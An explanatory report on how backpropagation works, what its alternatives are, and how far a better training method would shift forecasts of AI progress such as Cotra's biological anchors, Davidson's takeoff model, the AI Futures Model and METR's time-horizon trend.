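# Would alternatives to backpropagation change forecasts of AI progress?

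## What is backpropagation, and what would count as an alternative?

Backpropagation is an algorithm that works out, for every adjustable number in an artificial neural network, how much a small change in that number would change the network's error. A second procedure, gradient descent, then uses these results to adjust the numbers. Developers train nearly every modern AI system this way. *Memory Savings at What Cost?* (Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), which compares backpropagation with some alternatives, describes it as the dominant approach for large language models. Forecasts of AI progress mostly extend trends in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency, and researchers measured those trends on networks trained with backpropagation. Whether a different method would change the forecasts depends first on what "different" means, since people use "beyond backpropagation"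 for ideas that have little in common.

A *neural network* is a mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The weights are the network's *parameters*, and a large language model has billions of them. Training needs a *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next.

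The *gradient* lists, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. *Gradient descent* moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with fresh data, many thousands of times. The hard part is computing the gradient, because a parameter in the first layer affects the loss only through all the layers above it. Working out how much each parameter contributes to the loss is called the *credit assignment* problem, and backpropagation is one solution to it.

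### A worked example

Suppose a network has one input x, two hidden units and one output y. Weights w₁ and w₂ connect the input to the hidden units, and v₁ and v₂ connect the hidden units to the output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise (the "ReLU" function, common in practice). The loss is half the squared difference between the output and a target. The input is 2, the target is 2, and the weights are w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 1, v₁ = 3 and v₂ = −1.

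The forward pass runs from input to output. The hidden units take the values h₁ = 0.5 × 2 = 1 and h₂ = 1 × 2 = 2. The output is 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1, which is 1 too low, and the loss is ½ × 1² = 0.5.

The backward sweep starts from the output error, 1 − 2 = −1. The minus sign means that raising the output would lower the loss. The rest of the sweep uses only the chain rule of calculus, which says that if one quantity affects another through an intermediate one, the two rates of change are multiplied. Weight v₁ multiplies h₁ = 1, so its derivative is −1 × 1 = −1. For v₂ it is −1 × 2 = −2. The first hidden unit feeds the output through v₁ = 3, so its error is −1 × 3 = −3, and the second one's is −1 × −1 = 1. (If a hidden unit's sum had been negative, its slope would have been zero and no error would have passed through it.) Multiplying these errors by the input, 2, gives the derivatives for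 the first layer, −6 for w₁ and 2 for w₂.

Gradient descent then subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, here 0.01 times:

| Parameter | Before | Derivative of the loss | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | −6 | 0.56 |
| w₂ | 1 | 2 | 0.98 |
| v₁ | 3 | −1 | 3.01 |
| v₂ | −1 | −2 | −0.98 |

With the new weights the output is about 1.45 and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.15.

### Why it is cheap

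A more obvious way to estimate these slopes is to change each parameter slightly and run the network again. Raising w₁ by 0.01 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4418, a slope of about −5.8, close to the true −6. But every parameter needs its own run. This network needs only four extra runs, while one with a billion parameters would need a billion for a single update, which is impractical.

Backpropagation avoids this because it computes the errors at the hidden units once and reuses them for every weight below. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) reports that finding the whole gradient always takes less than six times as much computation as running the function itself, and typically two to three times as much, however many parameters there are. In its benchmark, a formula from physical chemistry with 50 variables, computing the gradient took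 about 29 times as long as evaluating the formula when the variables were nudged one at a time, and about twice as long with the backward method.

Mathematicians call this backward method reverse-mode automatic differentiation, and backpropagation is the special case for neural networks. Baydin and colleagues trace the first published description to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and a more formal treatment to Paul Werbos in 1974. Several people reinvented it before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

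For language models the cost has a standard formula. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so two arithmetic operations (FLOP). The backward sweep does that amount of work twice, once to find the derivatives for a layer's own weights and once to find the error to hand to the layer below. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

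C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this estimate in the work that made such accounting routine. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The rule leaves out some costs that grow with the length of the text, but it holds up well. When the research institute Epoch AI counted operations with a profiler, the backward sweep cost close to twice the forward pass in deep networks that process many examples at once. The exception was the first layer, where the ratio is one to one because there is no layer below to hand an error to.

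The rule also implies a limit on how much compute a replacement could save. *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022) splits the 6ND into three roughly equal parts: 2ND for the forward pass, 2ND for carrying the error back and 2ND for the weight updates. A method that eliminates only the 2ND for carrying the error back saves a third. One that needed only a single forward pass and still learned as much from each token would save two thirds, reducing compute by a factor of three. Any larger saving has to come from elsewhere, such as learning more per token or using hardware that runs forward passes far more efficiently.

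### What it costs

Backpropagation takes relatively little arithmetic but a lot of memory. In the worked example, the derivative for v₁ depended on the value of h₁, so the computer had to keep h₁ after the forward pass. A large model has to keep a great many such values. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online engineering guide, calculates that a model with 64 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, would need about 84 terabytes to store all of them when processing four million tokens at a time.

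In practice, nobody needs to store all the values. With *activation checkpointing*, the computer keeps only some of them and recomputes the others during the backward sweep. Memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers, so a 64-layer model keeps roughly eight layers' worth of values plus working space, but needs extra computation. This matters for judging the alternatives because low memory use is one of their main claimed advantages. Panchal and colleagues object that earlier studies compared them with plain backpropagation, without checkpointing.

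Backpropagation also makes layers wait, because the first layer cannot update until the forward pass has reached the output and the error has come back through every later layer. When a model spans thousands of chips, some of them sit idle during this wait. It is harder to say how much this slows training. Filipovich and colleagues put the hardware utilization of the best large training runs at around 50% in 2022, so even a method that removed every wait, including those unrelated to backpropagation, could at most have doubled the speed.

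Finally, the sweep multiplies slopes together, so every part of the network needs a usable slope. A unit that can output only 0 or 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so no error signal passes back through it. Frank Rosenblatt wrote about "back-propagating" errors in 1962, but his artificial neurons had this kind of output and he could not make the idea work.

This restriction applies to the network, but the goal it is trained toward can lack a slope. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a reward, which may be just a pass or fail from a program that checks its answer. A pass or fail has no slope, so the usual methods use backpropagation to find which parameter changes would make the attempted answer more likely, then scale those changes by the reward.

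### Three kinds of alternative

A *gradient estimator* keeps gradient descent and replaces only the backward sweep. The simplest version nudges all the parameters at once in a random direction and records how the loss changes. Suppose the direction in the worked example is +1 for each of the four weights. The loss then changes at a rate of −6 + 2 − 1 − 2 = −7, and the method estimates the gradient for every weight as −7, which has the wrong sign only for w₂. The average over enough random directions converges on the true gradient, so the debate about these methods is over how many directions a model with billions of parameters needs. *Evolution strategies* are gradient estimators that test a population of randomly perturbed copies of the model and move towards the copies that score best. Forward-mode differentiation also belongs to this family, and finds the exact rate of change along a chosen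 direction during one forward pass.

A *local learning rule* departs further from backpropagation. It updates each layer using nearby signals, or an error broadcast directly to that layer, and passes nothing back from layer to layer. In *direct feedback alignment*, the best-known broadcast method, each layer receives the output error multiplied by fixed random numbers. In the worked example, backpropagation multiplied the output error of −1 by the real weights, 3 and −1, to get hidden errors of −3 and 1. Direct feedback alignment might instead use random values of 0.5 and 0.8 and get −0.5 and −0.8, which would adjust the second hidden unit in the wrong direction. The method can still learn because the real weights tend to align with the random ones during training. It also allows all the layers to update at the same time. In *predictive coding*, another local rule, each layer predicts the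 activity of its neighbour and adjusts its weights to reduce the mismatch. Much of the interest in both methods comes from neuroscience, where it is hard to see how a brain could send errors back through the same connections that carried the signal forward.

The distinction between local rules and backpropagation is not always clear. To get direct feedback alignment working on language models, Filipovich and colleagues broadcast the error to each block of layers but ran ordinary backpropagation inside each block.

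A *new paradigm* changes what a system learns, from what data, or when. In *continual learning*, for example, a model keeps updating its parameters after release. *World models* learn to predict how an environment will change, often in response to actions. Neither idea specifies how to compute gradients, and researchers usually train both kinds of system by backpropagation. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an earlier change of this sort, which he calls "shifting the paradigm". In 2024, companies that had mainly scaled up the imitation of internet text began to scale up reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, still using backpropagation.

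A forecaster can learn very little about backpropagation from news that a laboratory has a new paradigm. The same is true of news about a new optimizer or architecture, which people sometimes mistake for a replacement. An *optimizer* is the rule for turning a gradient into a step. Adam, long the standard choice, adapts the step size for each parameter, and the newer Muon evens out the update to each weight matrix so that a few directions do not dominate it. An *architecture* is the layout of the network, such as the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models. Optimizers and architectures both still rely on backpropagation for the gradient. To judge a claim that backpropagation has been replaced, a reader can check whether the new method uses a gradient and, if so, how that gradient is computed.

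### How researchers measure a better method

Comparing training methods is tricky because almost any method improves with more computing power. The discussion here and the forecasts rely mainly on four terms.

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as compute, parameters or data grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with compute well spent, the loss followed

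L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α,

where C₀ is a constant and α is about 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Later versions add a floor, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can get rid of that part of the loss. The formula is a description of past training runs. It held over a remarkably wide range, but there is no guarantee that it carries over to a different way of training.

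The *scaling exponent* is the α in that formula, and small differences in it can greatly change the compute required. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times more compute with α = 0.05, but about 20,000 times more with α = 0.07. As compute grows, a method with a better exponent therefore eventually overtakes one with a worse exponent, even if it is far behind in small demonstrations. Changes in the exponent seem to be rare. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), a paper on a variant of the transformer, reports that recent studies found most proposed techniques shift the curve without changing its slope.

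A *compute multiplier* is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for a given performance. In Amodei's illustration, a 2× multiplier means that a coding ability that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. Amodei says that companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10. A method's multiplier can depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one token at a time. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2017, they estimated the advantage at about 77 times. The multiplier grew with the compute budget because the two designs had different scaling exponents. They found no such growth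 when they switched the optimizer from plain gradient descent to Adam.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers that have accumulated since some base year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with methods nine times as efficient as the base year's counts as 9 × 10²⁶. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, multiply yearly growth of 1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from more spending and 3× from better algorithms, and round the result down to 10× a year. The last factor is the shakiest. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better algorithms double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which works out to anything from 1.8× to 6.3× a year. (Economists sometimes use the term differently. For Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence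 Explosion*, it means the research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply by running AI models.)

Multiplying the gains together also assumes that each improvement helps as much in combination as it does alone, which may not be true. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements in one small model, the total gain over the LSTM was 7.9×, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7×. A new training method that gives a 3× gain on its own could easily add less to a system that already has the other improvements.

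## Which forecasts of AI progress assume backpropagation, and where does the assumption enter?

Some forecasting models include an explicit assumption about how efficiently a network learns. Others implicitly assume the efficiency of backpropagation, because they use trends fitted to networks trained that way. The rest extrapolate results, such as test scores or the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and would work the same way whatever training method produced those results.

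### Biological anchors

The most explicit model comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much training compute a transformative AI (one with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) would need if developers built it with the algorithms of 2020. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much. Nobody had trained such a system, so she took her starting points, or "anchors", from biology. For most of the anchors the formula is

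training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of separate learning experiences it needs. H is the length of each experience in seconds, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* describes this as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be a year or more for learning how to master new skills over several months.

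The assumption of gradient-based training enters through K and α. Cotra estimated them from how much data existing networks needed as they grew, and all of those networks were trained by gradient descent. Her central values for a transformative model are F = 10¹⁶ and P = 3 × 10¹⁴, with K around 1,700 and α around 0.8. These give about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ learning experiences. If each lasts a year (3 × 10⁷ seconds), the total is about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, close to the median of 10³⁸ from her full probability distributions.

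The formula has no separate term for the backward sweep. A method that found the same gradient with less computation could save at most a factor of three, which is small compared with uncertainties of several orders of magnitude. The model's forecast depends mainly on how much the learner gets out of its data.

The lifetime anchor uses neither K nor α. It multiplies the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, that a person takes to reach full productivity, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. The long-horizon estimate of 10³⁸ FLOP is fourteen orders of magnitude larger. One of the fourteen comes from the compute needed to run the model (10¹⁶ FLOP per second, against 10¹⁵ for the brain), and the other thirteen come from the amount of experience the learner needs.

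| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight | Experience needed, in human lifetimes | Assumed learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 1, before adjustments | About as efficient as a human child |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 1 million | Gradient-trained, typical horizon half a minute |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 300 million | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of years |
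| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 3 billion | Gradient-trained, typical horizon nine hours |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 10 trillion | Gradient-trained, typical horizon one year |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | – | A search about as efficient as natural selection |

The lifetimes come from dividing each median by 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and then by 32 years. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

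The anchors therefore cover a range of learning algorithms. Cotra writes that the evolution anchor reflects a belief that our optimization algorithms will be less efficient than gradient descent. The neural-network anchors assume gradient descent as it was in 2020, and the lifetime anchor assumes something much better. A forecaster who became convinced that researchers would soon find an algorithm that learns like a child would not need a new model, because moving weight to the lifetime anchor would do. (That anchor could also come true in another way, if a surprisingly small network turned out to be enough and could learn from very short tasks.)

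Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, and raised its median from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ because artificial systems tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind's AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft play. Gradient descent had not become dramatically more efficient with data in decades of use, so she doubted that researchers could design a learning rule that came close to human data efficiency. She also argued that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built the system already. For this reason she removed about 30% of the anchor's probability, which raised the median again, to 10²⁸.

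She thought a human-like learner was more likely to emerge from *meta-learning*, in which gradient descent slowly trains a network that can then pick up new skills quickly through its own internal process. If that works, backpropagation could produce AI that learns about as efficiently as people do.

Cotra also accounted for better algorithms by letting the compute requirement fall every year. For the three anchors that require the least compute, it halved about every three years, falling by a factor of at most 100 or 1,000 by 2100. The model could represent a larger breakthrough only as a switch to an anchor that requires less compute.

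One of her adjustments may have had little to do with the state of learning algorithms in 2020. David Schneider-Joseph points out, in a comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, that she judged how far machine learning lagged behind the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

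Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, used the same biological figures in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) but treated the algorithm as the unknown. Erdil lists what should be enough to match the brain on a task: the brain's running compute, a lifetime's worth of training compute, a lifetime's data, and a suitable training algorithm. Developers already have the first three for most tasks. Erdil assumes that the total compute needed to discover the algorithm could lie anywhere between what the field has already spent (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP) and a ceiling of 10⁴⁵ FLOP set by evolution, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If cumulative spending grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a roughly 20% chance of finding the algorithm. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but says the real chance of human-level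 AI by 2030 should be significantly higher than 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model keeps Cotra's approach to the compute requirement and adds a feedback loop. According to the forecasting group AI Futures (2025), the model divides software and hardware research into many tasks. AI automates more of these tasks as effective compute grows, and the extra research improves software, which raises effective compute further. A central parameter is the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of the tasks and one that can do all of them.

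Research turns into better software through what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. Its standard form is

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ / A^β,

where A is software efficiency, R is the research input (labour, whether human or AI, and compute for experiments) and the other letters are constants. When β is positive, progress gets harder as software improves, so research input has to keep rising just to hold the growth rate steady.

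The assumption of backpropagation enters this model in two places. The compute requirement uses Cotra's assumptions about data, and the constants in the growth formula have to be estimated from past improvements, which in recent AI were almost all to networks trained by backpropagation. If a new method made new easy gains available, a β estimated from the past would be too high and the forecast too slow. The formula also makes software improve smoothly as research accumulates, so it doesn't naturally allow for a sudden jump. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, has the same structure.

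### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures dropped the comparison with the brain in its own forecasting model, released in December 2025. It argues that METR's coding tests now give better evidence of how much effective compute advanced AI needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses these tests to measure an AI model's *time horizon*, the length of task (by how long it takes a person) that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

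The model links this horizon to effective compute and extrapolates the relationship. The forecasters then guess how long the horizon must be before AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone they call the Automated Coder. Projections of compute, researchers and software efficiency determine when effective compute reaches the level that corresponds to that horizon, with AI assistance speeding up the research. Later stages cover "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, and the path to superintelligence. Because most parameters are uncertain, the forecasters run the model many times with different values.

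The AI Futures model has no setting for the training algorithm. The algorithm's efficiency is built into the relationship between effective compute and time horizon, and into the past growth of software efficiency. A better training method would count as software progress, which accounts for most of the progress toward AGI in most of the model's simulations. The model also assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, considers this somewhat optimistic. He moved the overall median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data bottlenecks and unknown flaws in the model.

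AI Futures prefers a superexponential trend, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before, because it expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. With Daniel Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, switching to a plain exponential delays the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. The forecast therefore depends as much on a theoretical argument about where the trend must end up as on any measured property of the networks.

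### Trends in results

METR's own extrapolation is simpler. It assumes that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals,

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/T),

where H₀ is today's horizon and T the doubling time. Going from one hour to a working month of about 167 hours takes a little over seven doublings. At four months each, the pace that Kokotajlo attributes to the most recent period, this takes two and a half years. At eight months it takes five.

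The formula doesn't refer to training, so METR could test a system trained by evolution strategies or a local learning rule in the same way and plot its score on the same graph. But whether the trend continues may depend on how systems are trained, because the line only describes what developers achieved with the methods they used. The line became steeper in 2024 as developers gave models more time to reason and scaled up reinforcement learning. Kokotajlo thinks the growth rate may fall back once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. The training paradigm can evidently change the slope even while developers keep using backpropagation.

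The measurements also have problems. Kokotajlo notes that the people who set the reference times for the longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those who set them for the shorter tasks. Long tasks are expensive to build and time, and he worries that METR may have to stop measuring horizons by 2027.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. It jointly estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare systems tested on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, at 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. A forecaster can plot the best scores against their dates and extend the line, but still has to decide which score would amount to human-level AI, because the index does not define one.

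Revenue depends even less directly on the training method. AI Futures estimated that leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and that this revenue was multiplying by 4.1 each year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. AI Futures' forecasters give this extrapolation some weight but trust it less than their model.

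### How the forecasts have fared

Cotra's median date was around 2050, which now looks late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the error mostly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. It draws on John Crox's review of Davidson's model, in which Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. They were fairly close on spending and hardware prices, but they put algorithmic progress at a factor of about 1.3 a year when the real figure was about 3. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers for this input and acknowledged that she had spent less time on it than on any other.

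With the updated figures, Davidson's model gives much earlier dates. His original median was 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten, while AI Futures gives 2040 for his preferred settings. Crox's recalculation moves the median to 2030, and AI Futures reports dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median parameters give 2034.

Algorithmic progress is also the input that would reflect a new training method. The forecasters got it badly wrong even though the field kept using backpropagation throughout. Their error shows how much algorithmic progress can differ from forecasts, but it isn't evidence that the training method was about to change.

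Shorter-term forecasts have mostly been too cautious as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

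In March 2025 Todd named four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and better software around the models. All four kept working, and none required a replacement for backpropagation. But eighteen months is a short test, and it shows only how well forecasters do when the basic method stays the same.

AI Futures revised its dates in the opposite direction. The timelines model it published with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 had medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The December model gives about 2032. AI Futures attributes most of this to changes in the modelling rather than new evidence. For one version of the older model it breaks down a five-year delay:

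- About two years come from a smaller speed-up by AI assistance before the milestone. The old model had neglected diminishing returns to research and contained an interpolation bug.
- Revised parameters, mostly for the growth of the time horizon, add about a year.
- Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds another.
- The last year comes from treating compute for experiments as a separate input.

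Some of these changes are as large as the effect a decent new training method might have, so it is hard to infer much about algorithms from a shift in the published dates.

Some of the oldest forecasts have held up surprisingly well so far. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law and predicted human-level AI by 2029. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, has said since 2001 that there is a 50% chance of it by 2028. Both made their forecasts more than a decade before deep learning took over the field, which is weak evidence that a forecast based on compute can stay accurate when methods change. The evidence is weak because the dates have not arrived and other forecasts of the same type failed, such as Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI by 2010.

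### Can a trend anticipate a change of method?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected to Cotra's whole approach. He expected a paradigm shift that would make her calculations irrelevant and that nobody could reasonably describe as a gradual gain in efficiency. He also argued that if deep learning was only going to succeed in the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such shift had happened by early 2026. The scaling laws had mostly held, and forecast dates moved earlier because deep learning succeeded sooner. Yudkowsky's reasoning about dates allows for either outcome, since the field could succeed early through deep learning or through a better method.

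Erdil gives historical examples of extrapolation going wrong. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. That was true of most software at the time, but deep learning soon made the assumption obsolete. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far the field had come in twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. In both cases the forecasters based their predictions on existing methods just as those methods were changing. Erdil still considers extrapolation the more reliable approach for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but there is no trend to extrapolate for tasks it can't do at all.

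Critics of the *AI 2027* timelines model pointed out that METR's data cover few years and fit many different curves. In one comparison, two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, both matched the data closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. Data that fit both curves contain very little information about whether a new training method will change the trend, so the forecaster has to rely on prior beliefs.

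The modellers accept much of this. AI Futures says that only some of its parameters are based on data and that it would not confidently extend METR's trend for thirty years. As a rule of thumb, it expects a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Kokotajlo mentions the option of including a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope, but the December model doesn't do this. Instead, he and Lifland widen their final distributions by judgment. Lifland's 10th percentile is 2027 and his 90th is 2085.

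Kokotajlo sees two plausible limits to current systems, their inability to keep learning after release and their inefficient use of data. His main reply is that much larger versions of these systems could automate most AI research without overcoming either limit. He thinks new paradigms would follow soon afterwards, with AI doing much of the work of finding them. If so, a forecast of when AI research becomes automated needs no assumption about what replaces current methods. But if either limit blocks the automation itself, the trend would flatten before AI could help to fix it. The disagreement is mostly about whether either limit would block automation, and the shape of the trend so far can't resolve it.

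A method better than backpropagation would make the forecast date earlier in every model, but forecasts based on results would change only after someone had built and tested a system that uses the method.

| Model | Input affected | If a more efficient method arrives | If current methods stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Data needs (K, α, H) and the weights on the anchors | Earlier | Later, as weight moves toward the evolution anchor |
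| Erdil | Compute needed to find a brain-like algorithm | Higher chance by 2030 | Lower chance by 2030 |
| Davidson, GATE | Compute requirement and growth of software efficiency | Earlier, with a further gain from faster research | Later |
| AI Futures Model | Growth of software efficiency and its link to time horizon | Earlier | Later |
| METR's trend | None directly, only the later slope | Earlier, once tests show it | Later, once horizons level off |
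| Epoch Capabilities Index | None directly, only the later slope | Earlier, once scores show it | Later, once scores level off |

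## How far would a better training method move the dates?

In a forecast based on effective compute, it is easy to calculate how far a better training method would move the date. At recent growth rates, a method that needed a tenth of the compute for the same result would bring the date forward by only about ten months. It is much harder to know how fast effective compute would have grown without the new method, and whether the forecaster's trend already includes gains of this sort.

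### A one-off gain

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it reaches E₀ · gᵗ after t years, where E₀ is today's level. Suppose some milestone needs an amount E*. The trend gets there after

t* = ln(E* / E₀) / ln g

years. A method with a compute multiplier of k makes every operation count k times as much, so the starting level rises to kE₀ and the wait becomes

ln(E* / kE₀) / ln g = t* − ln k / ln g.

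The milestone arrives ln k / ln g years earlier. This saving doesn't depend on the threshold E*, so two forecasters who disagree by ten orders of magnitude about how much compute the milestone needs should still agree on how much time a given multiplier saves.

With compute growing 5× a year and algorithms improving 3× a year, g is 15. A threefold gain then saves ln 3 / ln 15 = 0.41 years, or about 5 months. A tenfold gain saves about 10 months, and a thousandfold gain saves 2.6 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same 5× for compute but a range of 2× to 6× for algorithms, so a tenfold gain would save 8 to 12 months.

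The newest estimate of compute growth is unchanged, but the one for algorithmic progress is higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows 5× a year. In the Epoch AI essay *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Together, these would make g about 50.

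Training compute could also grow more slowly. Part of its growth has come from longer training runs, whose duration has increased about 1.4× a year. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. If nothing else compensated, compute growth would then fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×. The leading companies have also been expanding faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5×. The companies can keep outpacing supply only while other users hold much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories' growth to depend more directly on total chip production once they have captured a larger share, perhaps within a few years. If spending stopped growing, compute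 would grow only as fast as chips improve per dollar, currently 1.49× a year.

| Yearly growth in compute and algorithms | g | Saved by a 3× method | Saved by a 10× method | Saved by a 1,000× method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× and 10× | 50 | 3 months | 7 months | 1.8 years |
| 5× and 3× | 15 | 5 months | 10 months | 2.6 years |
| 2.5× and 3× | 7.5 | 7 months | 14 months | 3.4 years |
| 2.5× and 1.6× | 4 | 10 months | 20 months | 5 years |
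| 1.49× and 1.6× (flat spending) | 2.4 | 15 months | 32 months | 8 years |

A better method therefore moves dates the most when other progress has slowed. While growth is fast, even a very good method only gets developers to results they would soon have reached anyway. To bring a date forward by five years at g = 15, a method would need a multiplier of 15⁵, or about 760,000. AI Futures moved the date of its coding milestone by the same five years when it replaced a superexponential trend with an exponential one.

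The formula assumes constant growth. If growth changes for reasons unrelated to the new method, the method saves the time that the old trend would have taken to cover the final factor of k before the milestone. The saving then depends on the growth rate just before the milestone, so a slowdown in compute growth in 2028 would affect the saving for a milestone due in 2032. In models where AI speeds up AI research, an early gain also accelerates later work, so it saves more time than the old trend would have taken over that final stretch.

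Switching methods also takes time. If a laboratory needs five months to rebuild its software and retune its training runs, and makes no other progress meanwhile, a threefold gain saves it no time at g = 15. The multiplier k also has to be measured against the best existing system. If a method beats plain backpropagation tenfold but can't be combined with existing improvements that give a threefold gain, k is only about 3.3.

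### What cheaper gradients can save

Training by backpropagation costs about 6ND operations, for N parameters and D tokens, and the forward pass accounts for 2ND of this. Suppose a new method trains a model of the same size using only forward passes, p of them per token, and needs D′ tokens to reach the same performance. It costs 2pND′, so its multiplier is

k = 6ND / 2pND′ = (3 / p) × (D / D′).

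The first factor is the saving from updates that use less compute. It can't exceed 3, because the network has to process each token at least once. The second factor is the saving from learning more per token, and it has no such limit.

Reaching the ceiling of 3 would save about five months at g = 15. A gradient estimator that compares two perturbed copies of the network needs two passes, so its ceiling is 1.5, which would save a little under two months. A local learning rule that only avoids sending the error back would save the same amount.

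Some practical details raise the ceiling slightly. If a developer saves memory by recomputing the whole forward pass during the backward pass, backpropagation takes 8ND operations and the ceiling becomes 4. If a new method also raised hardware utilization from 50% to 100%, the combined gain over backpropagation without recomputation would be 6×, or about eight months.

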